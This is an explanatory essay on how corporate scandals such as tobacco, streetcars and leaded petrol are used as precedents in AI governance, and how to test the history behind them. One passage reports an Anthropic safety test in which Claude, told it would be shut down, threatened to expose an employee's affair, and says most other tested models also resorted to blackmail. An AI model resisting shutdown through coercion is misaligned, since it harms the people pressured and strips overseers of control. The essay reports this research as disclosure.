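# Corporate wrongdoing stories as precedents in AI governance: how well the history holds up

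## What does it mean to use a corporate scandal as a precedent?

People debating how to govern artificial intelligence (AI) often cite the history of other industries. They argue that a cigarette maker or a car company once did something harmful, that AI companies resemble it in some way, and that the public should therefore expect the same from them or pass a law now. A past case used this way is a precedent, meaning a reason to expect or do something in a present case. Unlike an earlier court ruling, which can bind a later judge, a historical precedent binds nobody, and its strength depends on how accurate the history is and how well the comparison holds.

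Three American stories are especially familiar. Most people learn the popular version of each, the one told in films, journalism and political speech. The records may support all, part or very little of it.

In the popular version of the streetcar story, General Motors and its partners in the oil and tyre business bought the electric streetcar lines of American cities and scrapped them so that people would have to buy cars. The mayor of San Francisco told a Senate hearing much of this in 1974, as Bianco recounts in *Kennedy, 60 Minutes, and Roger Rabbit* (1998). The 1988 film *Who Framed Roger Rabbit* attributed the scheme to a fictional company, Cloverleaf.

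In the popular version of the tobacco story, cigarette companies knew their product killed people, hid what they knew and paid scientists to keep the question open. People who tell the story often add that the companies created a "playbook" that other industries then followed. *Social Studies of Science and denialism* takes this account partly from Wendell Potter, a former communications executive at a health insurer.

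The story of leaded petrol also has a popular version, in which the companies that added lead to motor fuel from the 1920s onwards, to stop engines knocking, knew all along that they were poisoning the public. In this version, they had a safer additive available but chose lead because it was more profitable.

The present case in these comparisons is the conduct of AI developers, the companies that train and release advanced general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) describes these models as costly to produce, because they take a great deal of data and computing power, and as a base for many applications. "Frontier" models are the most capable of them. Some critics use a wider label, "Big AI", which *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) defines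 to also include Apple and the chip maker Nvidia. Evidence about Big AI as a group therefore may not apply to a particular developer.

AI governance means all the arrangements that steer how AI companies build and sell their models. Besides law, *Governing Artificial Intelligence as a Macro Socio-Technical Regime* (2026) lists technical standards, audits, public procurement, international cooperation and organisations' own procedures.

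### Five claims inside one story

A scandal usually reaches the public as a single accusation made up of five claims, each of which could be right or wrong on its own. The claims concern what the company did (the act), what it knew and when (knowledge), what it was trying to achieve (intent), what its conduct caused (effect), and what would have happened if it had behaved differently (the counterfactual).

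Marlow, an invented company, sells a floor varnish that contains a strong solvent. In 1961 it buys Penrose, the only firm with a water-based varnish, and closes the Penrose factory within a year. In 1971 doctors report nerve damage in floor-layers who used Marlow's product. Journalists connect the purchase to the injuries, and a popular story develops that Marlow knew its varnish was crippling people, bought the safe alternative to keep it off the market, and so condemned a generation of floor-layers to injury. Decades later a historian gains access to the company's archive.

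| Component claim | The popular version | The archive |
|---|---|---|
| Act | Marlow bought Penrose and closed its factory | True |
| Knowledge | Marlow knew in 1961 that the solvent damaged nerves | False for 1961; true from 1964, when the company doctor reported tremors in eleven workers and the directors locked the report away |
| Intent | Marlow bought Penrose to bury the safer varnish | False; the directors wanted Penrose's shops, and the factory was losing money |
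| Effect | Marlow's varnish injured floor-layers | True |
| Counterfactual | Without the purchase, floor-layers would have switched to the safer varnish | Probably false; it took three days to dry, and its sales had halved before 1961 |

The historian could now publish an article on "the Marlow myth" and be right about the purchase, but that would not clear Marlow of withholding its doctor's report for seven years while it kept selling the varnish. The popular version leaves this out, though it is worse than anything Marlow did to Penrose.

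The example also shows that we can't say whether things would have gone better if Marlow had behaved well until we specify which act we mean. If Marlow had never bought Penrose, little would have changed, but if it had published the doctor's report in 1964, floor-layers could have opened windows and worn masks seven years earlier.

An action's effect is different from the counterfactual, which is what would have happened without the action. People easily confuse the two because, in everyday speech, causing a harm means making the difference between harm and no harm. Marlow's varnish injured the people who used it, even if a competitor was ready to sell them the same solvent the next morning. The injuries bear on blame and compensation, but whether there was such a competitor matters more to anyone who wants to know if stopping Marlow alone would have protected those people.

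Knowledge and intent are also easily confused, and popular versions of these stories encourage the confusion. Bianco borrows from the political scientist Deborah Stone the idea that conspiracy stories have a standard form, in which "harm has been deliberately caused or knowingly tolerated" by a few people at everyone else's expense. But a company that sets out to cause harm has a purpose that a company tolerating a known risk lacks, and a memo that proves one may not be evidence of the other. The streetcar dispute involves a similar distinction. CBS News' *The GM Trolley Conspiracy* accepts that a company under General Motors' control bought streetcar systems and that the systems later closed, but disputes the reason.

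### Concealment, manufactured doubt and capture

Accusations against companies lean on a few stock terms, and each of them commits the accuser to different component claims.

Concealment means that a company has evidence of harm and keeps it from the public or regulators, who don't have it. An accuser has to show that the company knew about the harm and withheld the evidence, and also that everyone else was unaware of it. If the danger is already described in medical journals, a company that keeps quiet about it may be behaving badly, but it is not concealing anything. An AI developer would be concealing evidence if, for example, its own tests showed that a model could help an amateur make a dangerous virus and it released the model without telling anybody the result.

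Manufactured doubt means paying for research, experts or publicity to make a well-supported finding look unsettled. The evidence may be entirely public, but the company tries to change how people interpret it. Goldberg and Vandenberg (2021), in *The science of spin*, compared five cases, including the tobacco, coal and sugar industries, and listed 28 tactics. All five organisations attacked the design of unwelcome studies, recruited reputable people and misrepresented data. The list also includes hiding incriminating information, which is clearer to treat separately as concealment because a company can hide a document without disputing the science, and vice versa.

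The difficult part of a charge of manufactured doubt is proving intent. A company may pay for a study because its managers honestly think the critics are wrong, and Goldberg and Vandenberg concede that one cannot always determine the intent behind an organisation's actions. It also matters when the company disputed the finding. Doing so is ordinary science when the finding rests on two small studies, but not after twenty years of confirmation.

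Regulatory capture occurs when a regulator consistently serves the industry it oversees instead of the public. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes firms subtly shaping rules to suit their business, and adds that the process need not be corrupt. Officials may depend on the industry for technical knowledge, or share the outlook of people in the industry because they come from the same places.

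Writers disagree about how much the term "capture" should cover. The economist Ernesto Dal Bó, quoted in *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), defines it broadly as special interests affecting state action in any form. By that definition, almost any law that lobbyists influenced would count. In *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues require both a policy outcome that goes against the public interest and industry influence that caused it. This excludes lobbying that leads to a good law, as well as bad laws that officials devised on their own. The narrower definition is more useful for judging a precedent because anyone alleging capture must argue for both the effect and its cause. However, it requires someone to define the public interest, and Wei and colleagues collected 14 different goals for regulation across 17 interviews with AI policy experts.

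Capture can also produce too much regulation or too little. In the economist George Stigler's classic 1971 theory, established firms want strict rules because such rules keep newcomers out. Most of the experts who spoke to Wei and colleagues feared the opposite, weak rules for AI or none. People can therefore cite either the industry's support for a bill or its opposition as evidence of capture, but neither proves much alone.

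### What a precedent can be for

People cite a corporate scandal as a precedent to show that something can happen, to show that it usually happens, or to recommend a remedy. Each use requires different historical evidence, so someone can describe a scandal accurately and still draw a conclusion it doesn't support.

A precedent needs the least support when it is used only to show that something can happen. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) distinguishes analogies that make a hypothesis probable from those that only show it is worth investigating. One of its examples of the second kind comes from the chemist Joseph Priestley. In 1769 he noted that a hollow charged sphere exerts no electrical influence on anything inside it, just as a hollow shell exerts no gravitational pull on anything inside it. He suggested that electrical force might weaken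 with the square of the distance, as gravity does. The analogy gave good reason to investigate the idea, but no estimate of how likely it was to be true.

One well-documented case is enough to show that a kind of corporate wrongdoing is possible. If a single company hid a lethal hazard for years, then "no company would do that" is false, however unusual the company was. Parts of the story can be wrong as long as the parts that support the conclusion are right. Marlow's conduct would show that directors can suppress a medical report, but not that a company can kill off a better product by buying it, because customers were already abandoning that product. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) cites tobacco around 1965 and fossil fuels around 1985 as debates in which calls for better evidence served to delay regulation. If that history is right, the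 two cases show that such calls can serve to delay regulation, but not that any particular call today does.

Showing that something usually happens takes far more than one case, but many arguments from precedent assume it without the extra evidence. Aristotle gave an example: the Thebans' war against their neighbours the Phocians was an evil, so war against neighbours is an evil, so Athens, a neighbour of Thebes, would do wrong to fight the Thebans. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the final step is sound deduction, but the general rule it relies on comes from a single case. An argument about AI can take the same form: tobacco companies hid the harm they did, so companies with profitable, dangerous products hide harm, so AI developers, which are such companies, are hiding harm. More documents about tobacco would strengthen the claim about tobacco companies, but not the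 general rule drawn from it.

A base rate could support the second statement, because it measures how often a kind of conduct occurs among all comparable companies, not only the notorious ones. Five stories about companies that hid a hazard would read the same whether there were six comparable companies, which would make concealment close to normal, or five hundred, which would mean that one company in a hundred did it.

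Collecting more scandals does not solve the problem, because these cases became known through the wrongdoing under study (a selection effect). A company that found a hazard and quietly withdrew the product left behind no trial, leaked memo or film. Goldberg and Vandenberg chose their five cases because they were destructive and well documented. That is a sensible way to catalogue tactics, but it cannot show how often companies use them.

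Deciding which companies are comparable needs an argument too. Cigarette makers and AI developers share many features, and most of them, such as having expensive offices, are probably irrelevant. The philosopher Mary Hesse proposed that the features two cases share should be causally connected to the feature one wants to infer. If cigarette makers hid evidence because nearly all their income came from one product, then an AI developer's sources of income are relevant. Hesse's condition may be too strict as a general rule, since a strong statistical pattern can support a prediction before anyone knows its cause, but a single historical case provides no such pattern.

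The history of a scandal supports a remedy only if there is evidence that the remedy would have changed the outcome then and reason to think it would work the same way now. In the invented case, a law against buying up competitors would have saved hardly anyone, while a duty to report illness among workers might have saved many. A campaigner who trusted the popular version of the story would have pressed for the merger law.

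When a scandal is used to argue for a remedy, intent matters less than popular versions of the story suggest. A duty to disclose test results covers both a company that hides a report out of greed and one that files it and forgets it. Bommasani and colleagues use tobacco and the oil industry's internal climate research to argue for transparency and independent checks on safety claims, and they say explicitly that they are not attributing those industries' motives to AI companies. They also say they focused on moments when regulation could have made a difference, which is the right place to look. A remedy can also be worthwhile when the problem it addresses is rare. Fire codes, for example, are worth having even though most buildings never burn down.

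How closely the two industries must resemble each other depends on what someone wants to take from the comparison. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Copying an institution requires close similarity, but a warning about what is likely to fail can rest on a difference between the cases. For example, inspectors can track uranium far more easily than software, which is a reason to doubt that a copy of the International Atomic Energy Agency would work for AI. Hatz also cites the philosopher Toby Ord's point that history offers no direct counterfactuals. This complicates every argument for a remedy, because a memo may prove what a company knew, but no record can show what would have happened under a law that nobody passed.

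## Who cites these stories in AI debates, and to prove what?

Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, has compared his own industry with cigarette makers. In November 2025 he explained on the CBS programme *60 Minutes* why Anthropic talks so much about the dangers of its own product. He said AI companies that kept quiet could end up like the cigarette and opioid companies, which knew of dangers, didn't talk about them and didn't prevent them. His comparison was about concealment, and he claimed only that it could happen in the AI industry.

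CBS News' *Anthropic CEO warns that without guardrails, AI could be on dangerous path* describes a test in which Anthropic's researchers gave their model, Claude, control of an email account at an invented firm. Claude found messages showing that it was about to be shut down and that the only employee who could prevent this was having an affair. It threatened to expose him. Anthropic disclosed the result and said that almost all the popular models it tested from other companies had also resorted to blackmail.

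When Anthropic publishes an embarrassing result, it does the opposite of what Amodei accuses the cigarette makers of doing. But it could still be concealing other results, and only someone with access to its internal records could rule that out.

Some of Amodei's critics say he exaggerates AI's dangers to improve Anthropic's reputation and sales, and call this "safety theater". Amodei replied that people can already verify some of his warnings, while others depend on the future. That distinction is fair, because another laboratory can repeat the blackmail test today, but nobody can yet check his prediction that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within five years.

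Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, went further that same month, after Anthropic announced that it had stopped a large cyberattack carried out mostly by AI. *‘I’m deeply uncomfortable’* (Rogelberg, 2025) quotes his reply to a US senator on social media: "You're being played by people who want regulatory capture." LeCun thought the companies were frightening legislators into banning open-source models, which anyone can download and modify. This is the kind of capture George Stigler described, which works through strict rules rather than weak ones. Meta released open-source models itself, so LeCun had an interest in the matter too.

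### Tobacco as a contrast

Kayser-Bril (2026) sets out this suspicion at greater length in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, published in April 2026 by AlgorithmWatch, an organisation that investigates automated decision-making. He starts with a December 1953 meeting where cigarette executives decided to call for more research instead of fighting the scientific findings directly. He argues that AI executives instead talk about future catastrophes, such as the end of civilisation, so that present harms like discrimination and deepfakes seem small and their companies seem to be the only ones able to control what they have made.

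His evidence is mostly about timing. Official documents on AI from the United States in 2016 and the European Commission in 2021 did not list societal collapse among the risks. In March 2023, while European politicians were negotiating the AI Act, Elon Musk and some other executives called for a pause in building new language models, but none of them paused. By September the Commission's president was repeating the warning about extinction, and a few months later she pushed to weaken the Act.

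This sequence shows that talk of catastrophe may have been convenient for the companies. It is weaker evidence that they adopted it for that reason, and Kayser-Bril thinks a secret agreement is unlikely. The call for a pause also came from outside the industry. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit led by the physicist Max Tegmark, published the letter, and many signatories were academics. Stronger evidence that the executives who signed were insincere would be private messages in which they dismissed the danger, or a record of them fighting every rule that addressed it.

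Amodei and Kayser-Bril therefore draw incompatible tests from the tobacco story. Amodei thinks a company that warns the public is avoiding the cigarette makers' mistake, while Kayser-Bril thinks it may have improved on their method. Anyone who accepts both ideas will find AI developers guilty whether they speak or stay silent, so their public statements can't settle the question. Judging the companies requires checking whether those statements match what they know and how they behave when a warning would cost them money.

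Kayser-Bril also claims that most businesses in the twentieth century responded to unfavourable science by sowing doubt on an industrial scale, and that "all industries followed suit" after tobacco. That is a very high base rate, and he offers no count of industries to support it. His argument about AI doesn't depend on it, since he thinks AI companies are doing something else.

One of Kayser-Bril's supporting examples resembles the streetcar story, with a car maker undermining a railway. He writes that in 2013 Musk promoted the hyperloop, a proposed system of passenger capsules, "in order to derail" California's planned high-speed train, and that Musk succeeded. Musk did publish the proposal, but establishing his intent would take evidence from his own words or papers. His success is doubtful, because California began building the line in 2015. Kayser-Bril treats the episode as proof that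 Musk had already used distraction as a strategy, which requires the claim about intent to be true but not the claim about success.

### From similar methods to "just like"

Two months after the pause letter, Tegmark helped spread the tobacco comparison. Jacobin's *Big Tech Is Taking Cues From Big Tobacco's Playbook* (2023) reports that he recommended *The Grey Hoodie Project* (2021), a paper by Mohamed Abdalla and Moustafa Abdalla on the technology industry's influence over universities. The paper compares large technology companies' research funding with the tobacco industry's.

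Abdalla and Abdalla argued that tobacco and technology companies both used grants to look socially responsible, to influence events and decisions at universities, to affect which questions scientists studied, and to find sympathetic academics. They cited tobacco to show that funding can distort research, and wanted universities to discuss whether to accept such money and on what conditions. A university could hold that discussion without deciding whether any technology company means to corrupt anyone, because a grant can influence a researcher even if the donor has good intentions.

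According to a Jacobin article, technology companies are "aping" the tobacco industry and have "infiltrated" the institutions that study AI. Similarity alone does not show copying, or the intent that copying would suggest, because two industries can arrive at the same method independently if both sell a product that scientists criticise and have money to give to scientists. To show that one copied the other, a historian would look for shared consultants or lawyers, or for managers who had studied the earlier campaign.

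The cognitive scientist Olivia Guest makes a still broader argument. In *We've been here before!*, Guest (2026) writes that companies have lied to sell products many times, "just like" AI companies now, and that there is no reason to assume the AI industry is different. Here she uses the past to infer what companies usually do, which makes dishonesty the default assumption. She also thinks there is positive evidence that AI companies are knowingly misleading the public, a claim about the present that has to rest on evidence about those companies.

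To support that default, Guest cites *Late lessons from early warnings*, a 2013 collection of case studies that the European Environment Agency assembled to show the damage done when people ignore or misuse the precautionary principle. The collection is good evidence that early warnings can go unheeded for a long time and that great harm can follow. But it has the same selection effect as Goldberg and Vandenberg's five cases, so it can't be used to estimate how often companies lie.

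### Counting capture in the news

Birhane and colleagues made the most systematic attempt to support such comparisons with data. Seven experts met weekly for more than ten months to discuss news reports about AI regulation. They combined their notes with earlier research on capture, including work on the tobacco, oil and pharmaceutical industries, and produced a list of 27 "mechanisms" in five categories.

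| Category | Number of mechanisms | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Direct influence on policy | 4 | Lobbying; political contributions |
| Conflicting involvement | 3 | Officials who move into jobs at companies they regulated; officials who own a stake in them |
| Market influence | 4 | Industry groups that set standards without anyone else involved |
| Elusion of law | 6 | Disregarding existing laws; retaliating against whistleblowers |
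| Epistemic and discourse influence | 10 | Funding research; exaggerating what a technology can do; governments repeating the industry's arguments |

Birhane and colleagues then applied the list to 100 news articles from two sources and found 249 instances. That number means little unless the reader knows how they chose the articles.

The first 25 articles were drawn at random from 100 that researchers had shared in a private discussion forum. The forum set was deliberately limited to articles about regulation and the capture of public debate, so unsurprisingly all 25 contained at least one mechanism. The team used this set to check that its categories worked.

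For the other 75, the team searched Google News for articles on AI policy in the United States, the European Union and the United Kingdom. The search returned 24,629 results from three periods around international AI summits in Britain, South Korea and France. The first period also included the final negotiations over the EU's AI Act. The team kept only Reuters articles, because an earlier analysis had rated Reuters the most reliable source, and filtered the titles for words such as "regulat", "antitrust", "Musk" and "OpenAI". That left 683 articles, which a manual check of the titles reduced to 181. The team then sampled 75 of these, replacing any that were near-duplicates or not about AI regulation.

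The forum articles averaged 3.2 instances of capture each and the Reuters articles 2.3, and 11 of the 75 Reuters articles contained none. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the forum articles and 3% of the Reuters articles, and officials changing sides appeared in 24% and 5%. Neither lobbying figure measures how much AI companies lobby. Reuters may seldom mention lobbying because it is routine, while people in a forum about capture have good reason to share articles that expose it. The gap between the two sets shows how strongly the choice of articles affects the count, so the team was right to add a more systematic search.

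Two members of the team labelled every article independently before comparing their labels. They chose exactly the same mechanisms for 21 of the 100 articles, shared at least one for another 44, and shared none for the remaining 35. Exact agreement is hard to reach with 27 options, several of which overlap, but complete disagreement on 35 articles suggests that the categories leave a lot to the reader's judgement.

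One disagreement concerned a report that the French AI company Mistral had partnered with a German defence firm, apparently to build closer ties with the German government. One annotator labelled this as economic coercion of a government and the other did not. After discussion, they restricted the category to explicit threats and dropped the label. The pairs also settled their other differences through discussion, and left out any mechanism when one of them still thought the evidence insufficient. This process left 249 instances. A team with different views about business could apply the same list and get a different number.

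The count also mixes several kinds of conduct. Some mechanisms describe officials, such as a minister who owns shares in a company or a government that repeats the industry's arguments, so the 249 are not all things that AI companies did. Others, such as complaining about unfair rules, are common in every industry. Most importantly for a comparison with tobacco, a single mechanism covers disregarding, minimising and hiding the risks of AI, so its total doesn't show how often companies concealed a risk rather than played down one that everyone knows about.

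Birhane and colleagues write that their study "does not seek to quantify the extent to which capture occurs", and it can't establish whether the mechanisms changed any regulation. Without evidence of such a change, the 249 instances are reports of things that could lead to capture, but none is yet a case of it by the narrower definition of Wei and colleagues.

Elsewhere the paper uses much stronger language, emphasising the "extent and breadth" of capture and saying policymakers should treat it as an emergency. Birhane and colleagues' summary on their own website warns of a significant threat to the rule of law and omits the sentence about not measuring extent. It also describes all 100 articles as coming from around the summits and the AI Act negotiations, although the paper describes that search only for the 75 from Reuters. A journalist who read only the summary could easily conclude that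 the team had measured how captured AI regulation is.

The paper says that many of the mechanisms "mirror" strategies of the tobacco, pharmaceutical and oil industries. Some of that resemblance comes from the method, because the team drew on research about those industries when it wrote its list of mechanisms. Finding items from the list in AI news shows that AI companies and governments do some of the same things, but not that they do them more than supermarkets or airlines do, since nobody applied the list to supermarket or airline news.

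The study is more useful as a collection of cases. It includes ten in which prominent people moved between government and industry: six in the United States, three in Britain and one in France. In four of them, the official still held a stake in a company while in office. Such conflicts of interest clearly arise in AI policy. The study supports a narrower comparison than Guest's "just like", because Birhane and colleagues document similar tactics of influence but do not show that AI developers lie about their products as cigarette makers did.

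### Remedies borrowed from other industries

Birhane and colleagues also draw remedies from the older industries. They use work on tobacco to recommend binding rules for meetings between government and industry, a clear separation of public and private interests, and protection for academic research. Their more general advice on transparency and outside scrutiny comes from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development. Birhane and colleagues add that such safeguards are hard to introduce once capture is under way, and that campaigners may then have to use protests, lawsuits and economic pressure.

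The paper acknowledges that efforts to hold tobacco, drug and oil companies to account have often fallen short. Its best evidence of success is about campaigning. It cites a review that found strong evidence that climate activism can shift public opinion, and moderate evidence that it can influence voting. It also credits campaigners with helping to change the US government's position on patent rules for Covid-19 products in 2021. These examples support public campaigns more than rules about meetings, for which the paper gives no comparable result.

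Thalidomide, which the paper mentions only in its introduction, may be a better precedent for regulation. The drug caused deaths and birth defects in thousands of children at a time when standards for testing medicines before sale were inadequate, and governments reformed drug safety afterwards. This remedy addressed the failure directly, since better testing could have revealed the harm before pregnant women took the drug. Anyone applying the precedent to AI would still have to show that tests before release can detect the harms in question.

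### The "Big Tobacco moment"

Journalists often use "Big Tobacco" to refer to what eventually happened to the cigarette companies in court rather than their earlier conduct. In March 2026 Meta lost two prominent cases over harm to young users, and plaintiffs, politicians and commentators called the losses social media's "big tobacco" moment. John Herrman's New York Magazine column, *AI's 'Big Tobacco' Moment Is Coming* (2026), extended the phrase to AI in April. He wondered whether OpenAI had recently bought TBPN, a friendly business podcast, because the AI industry had watched the public turn against social media. *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment* (Stan, 2026) applied the phrase in June to lawsuits against AI developers.

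These headlines predict how the public and the courts will behave. Such predictions need to account for industries that survived similar lawsuits. American cities sued gun makers in the late 1990s, partly in imitation of the tobacco cases, and in 2005 Congress protected the gun industry from most such claims. An industry can lose in court after decades of winning, as tobacco companies did, but a wave of lawsuits can also lead to a law that protects the defendants.

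Meta's defenders attacked the comparison with tobacco. *AI's 'Big Tobacco' Moment Is Coming* recounts that the company's head of communications shared a podcast which argued that tobacco is a chemical, while social media is a way of delivering speech. He also shared a comment by John Coogan, a host of TBPN, that nicotine makes cigarettes addictive, whereas other people's posts draw users to social media. Coogan's distinction matters because it concerns the cause of the harm, but it is less help to an AI developer. A chatbot's replies come from the company's own model, so the company can't attribute the attraction to other users.

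People nevertheless use evidence about social media in arguments about AI without much attention to such differences. In *It's now official, tech is the new tobacco*, a piece about social media, the philosopher Cailin O'Connor wrote in October 2026 that new court documents show Meta working to control the science of its products. Her accusation is close to manufactured doubt. She describes a paper she wrote with colleagues as arguing that technology companies seem to be using the tobacco industry's methods on social media research. Birhane and colleagues cite the same paper for ways in which "AI companies" skew research, such as publishing their internal findings selectively.

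O'Connor's headline has "tech" as its subject, so a reader could take it to cover both Meta and Anthropic. The wider label is reasonable for Meta, which runs social networks and trains AI models. It tells us much less about Anthropic, which has no social network and whose researchers did not write the documents in the Meta case.

### Leaded petrol and an imaginary oil company

In AI debates, people usually cite leaded petrol to warn about those who press ahead despite the risks. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that an AI far more capable than humans, built with anything like current methods, would kill everyone. They cite leaded petrol as an example of an industry that kept selling a harmful product despite warnings. The Guardian's reviewer replied that many predicted catastrophes have not happened.

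The reviewer's list of failed predictions works against anyone who thinks a warning is probably right because some earlier warnings were. Yudkowsky and Soares use leaded petrol only to answer the objection that intelligent people would never continue with something so dangerous, and false alarms about other things don't weaken that answer, however many there were. The list would also need sorting, because some catastrophes are averted when people believe the warning and act on it.

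The history of leaded petrol can't support the main claim of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Governments eventually removed lead from motor fuel and people lived to study the damage, whereas Yudkowsky and Soares think humanity would get no second attempt with a superhuman AI. That belief depends on technical arguments about how such a system would behave, and the history of petrol has no bearing on those arguments.

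Andrew Miller's essay *Mustard Gas, Dynamite, Leaded Gasoline, and A.I* (Changing Lanes, 2024) compares leaded petrol with two other inventions and draws a different lesson about AI from each. Countries outlawed chemical weapons in 1925, only twelve years after a laboratory accident revealed what mustard gas could do, so Miller recommends international agreements against dangerous AI. Dynamite gave the Prussians an advantage over the French in 1870, so he wants useful AI tools to be widely available, especially to people working on defence. He concludes from leaded petrol that developers should listen to critics before a harmful system becomes widespread.

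Miller thinks different AI systems may resemble different inventions, which makes the advice consistent, but the choice of precedent then largely decides the policy. Someone who compares a model that can design both vaccines and viruses to dynamite will want to share it, while someone who compares it to mustard gas will want to restrict access to it. To settle their disagreement, they would have to find out how much the model helps an attacker compared with a defender, which they can't learn from the history of explosives.

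Miller also repeats the popular version of the petrol story in the essay. He writes that General Motors had a non-toxic alternative in ethanol but could not patent it, "so it was suppressed". This is a claim about the company's motives, and it implies that drivers could have had safe fuel instead. His advice depends on neither point, only on the fact that critics such as Alice Hamilton, a Harvard expert on industrial poisons, warned about lead in 1925 and the industry dismissed them. Even if ethanol had never been a practical substitute, there would still have been good reason to listen to Hamilton.

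Some comparisons with a notorious company are purely hypothetical. In March 2023 the blogger Scott Alexander responded to a statement in which OpenAI promised to become more careful as its systems grew more powerful. He asked readers to imagine that ExxonMobil had published an excellent statement on climate change, promising to do everything environmentalists wanted once the problem became serious, while it kept producing oil. An environmentalist might be grateful for the statement and still wonder whether to believe it.

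Alexander invented the Exxon statement, so his example isn't a precedent, and correcting the history of Exxon, including what its scientists found about the climate, would not affect his argument. His point is about incentives. A company gives up very little by promising to stop a profitable activity later, because it can continue in the meantime. Readers could judge whether OpenAI would keep its promise only from what OpenAI did as its models improved.

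## How can a historical story be tested before it carries an argument?

Unlike Scott Alexander's imaginary Exxon statement, most arguments from precedent need something to have really happened. Anyone who wants to use such an argument, or to answer one, can check the history in seven steps:

1. Write down the story's component claims.
2. Find the earliest source for each claim.
3. Rank the sources.
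4. Read what any court actually decided.
5. Find the strongest historian who disagrees.
6. Test the counterfactual in places where the accused company was absent.
7. List the likenesses and differences between the old case and the present one.

The comparison with the present comes last on purpose, because people who begin with it tend to remember the history in whatever form fits.

Tarrant is an invented company that makes lorries. In 1934 it bought twelve canals, and by 1954 it had closed eleven of them. In the popular version of the story, Tarrant secretly meant to close the canals so that traders would have to buy lorries, and goods would still travel by water today if it had left the canals alone.

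### Putting numbers on the claims

The story needs an act (Tarrant bought the canals and closed them), a hidden intent (to force traders onto lorries) and a decisive effect (the canals would otherwise have survived). Suppose a reader who has seen some of the evidence is 99% sure of the act. Given the act, they put the chance of the hidden intent at 30%. Given both, they put the chance that the purchases were decisive at 10%. The chance that the whole story is true is the product of the three:

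0.99 × 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.0297

So the story as a whole is about 3% likely, although its first part is nearly certain. The deeds of sale prove only that first part, which nobody doubted.

The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman showed in 1983 that people often judge a detailed description to be more probable than one of its own parts, which it can't be. A villain's motive makes the Tarrant story more convincing, even though every added claim is one more that could be wrong.

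How much the 3% matters depends on what the precedent is for. A campaigner for a law against such purchases, for example, needs to show the act and the effect, but not the motive. If the motive made no difference to what happened to the canals, the chance that both the act and the effect are true is 0.99 × 0.1, or about 10%.

Sceptics can abuse this arithmetic by splitting almost any true story into enough claims to make it look doubtful. Ten claims at 90% each multiply to 35%. The multiplication is valid only if each figure is the chance of that claim given that all the earlier ones are true, and people who estimate the claims separately often set the later figures too low. A company that wanted to eliminate canals would probably have bought the ones that threatened its sales, so proof of that intent could also justify raising the 10%.

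### Finding and ranking the sources

A timeline is the easiest way to start checking the sources. The political scientist Richard Neustadt and the historian Ernest May recommended one in *Thinking in Time* (1986), their book on how officials use history. To test a story, it helps to list the date of the earliest source for each event alongside the date of the event itself. Newspapers reported Tarrant's purchases in 1934. The motive first appears in a campaigner's 1971 pamphlet, and the claim that the canals would have survived comes from a 1985 television documentary.

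The claimed motive could still be true despite the 37-year gap, since the campaigner may have been the first outsider to read the company's letters. But the gap makes it important to check what the campaigner had seen. If the pamphlet has no references and ten later books rely on it, the claim still rests on a single poor source.

By default, records made at the time deserve the most weight, followed by sworn testimony, court findings, later advocacy and film. People writing at the time did not know how things would turn out, and usually weren't writing for posterity. Witnesses under oath risk punishment for lying and face hostile questions, but they may be recalling events from twenty years earlier. Judges and juries hear both sides, but they rely on such records and testimony and have no first-hand knowledge of the events. Advocates can leave out whatever is inconvenient. Films provide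 almost no evidence of what happened, though they are excellent evidence of the popular version.

This ranking of sources has exceptions. A director who expects a lawsuit may dictate minutes for a future judge to read. A private letter, or even a frank memoir, is then better evidence than the minutes.

May, Neustadt and Zelikow's *Reasoning from History* (1996), the syllabus of a Harvard course, has students practise this on the killing of South Vietnam's president, Ngo Dinh Diem, in 1963. They watch a television documentary and read more than eighty American government documents from that summer and autumn before they read three later accounts by officials of the time, including the former defence secretary Robert McNamara. They then go back to the documents to decide who was responsible. Students also consider why the question of responsibility matters so much to McNamara and to Roger Hilsman,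 another former official. This is worth considering for any witness, because someone with a reputation to protect can sincerely misremember.

Another question on the syllabus is what information students want but cannot find in the documents. In company history, these gaps are rarely random. A firm that lost a big lawsuit may have had to hand over its files, while a competitor that behaved just as badly but settled early kept its files private. Firms also merge, go bankrupt and throw records away. So a historian can know one company's internal discussions in detail and have nothing from its competitors, which makes the first company look uniquely wicked.

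### What a single document can prove

Political scientists test historical stories by process tracing, which means examining particular pieces of evidence from inside one case to find out what caused what. *Understanding Process Tracing* (Collier, 2011) sets out four tests, which go back to the political scientist Stephen Van Evera.

A "hoop" test checks for evidence that must exist if a claim is true. If Tarrant closed the canals to sell lorries to the traders who used them, it must have planned to sell lorries in the canal towns. If its sales plans leave those towns out, the claim is almost certainly false. Finding the towns in the plans strengthens the claim only slightly, because a lorry maker would want to sell there anyway.

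A "smoking-gun" test is a search for evidence that would nearly prove a claim. An example would be minutes from a meeting before the purchase, in which the directors agree to buy the canals and close them so that traders will need lorries. Failing to find such minutes weakens the claim only slightly, since people with a discreditable plan often avoid writing it down.

The other two tests are the weakest and the strongest. A "straw in the wind", such as a rude remark about canals in the chairman's diary, shifts the odds slightly without settling the question. A "doubly decisive" test confirms one explanation and eliminates all the others. A single document is hardly ever enough for that, so researchers usually have to combine several weaker tests.

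A 2019 addendum to Collier's article recommends using Bayes' rule to treat the tests as matters of degree. The rule shows how far to revise a belief, given how likely the evidence would be if the claim were true and how likely if it were false. The table starts from the reader's 30% belief in Tarrant's hidden intent. The figures are again invented.

| Evidence | Chance of it if the intent was real | Chance of it if not | Belief if the evidence is there | Belief if it isn't |
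|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales plans include the canal towns | 95% | 60% | 40% | 5% |
| Directors' minute ordering closure to sell lorries | 20% | 1% | 90% | 26% |

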